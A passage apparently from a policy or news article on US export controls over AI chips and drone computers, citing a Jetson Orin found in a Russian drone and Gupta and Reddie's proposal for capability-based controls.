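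In October 2022, the United States restricted China's access to the powerful chips used to train large AI models. These limits barely affect small guidance models, and Gupta and Reddie point out that Chinese companies have trained leading large models on chips that the rules allowed.

Exports of the small computers inside drones are hard to control too. Ukraine's military intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a kind of computer Ukraine also uses, in Russia's V2U drone, although the United States bans such exports to Russia. Russia would need about 36,000 a year to put one in every jet-powered drone that Ukrainian intelligence estimates it builds. That is a modest quantity to smuggle, and a less capable substitute would be enough for some tasks. Controls on data-centre chips could still affect cheap weapons by slowing the large models that sort intelligence and find targets.

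Gupta and Reddie would base controls on what an AI system can demonstrably do, using regularly updated tests of abilities that matter for weapons. These tests would measure the danger better than a count of training operations, and they could work for American companies that want export licences. They would do little about Russian or Chinese weapons software, because American regulators cannot test models that those governments keep secret.
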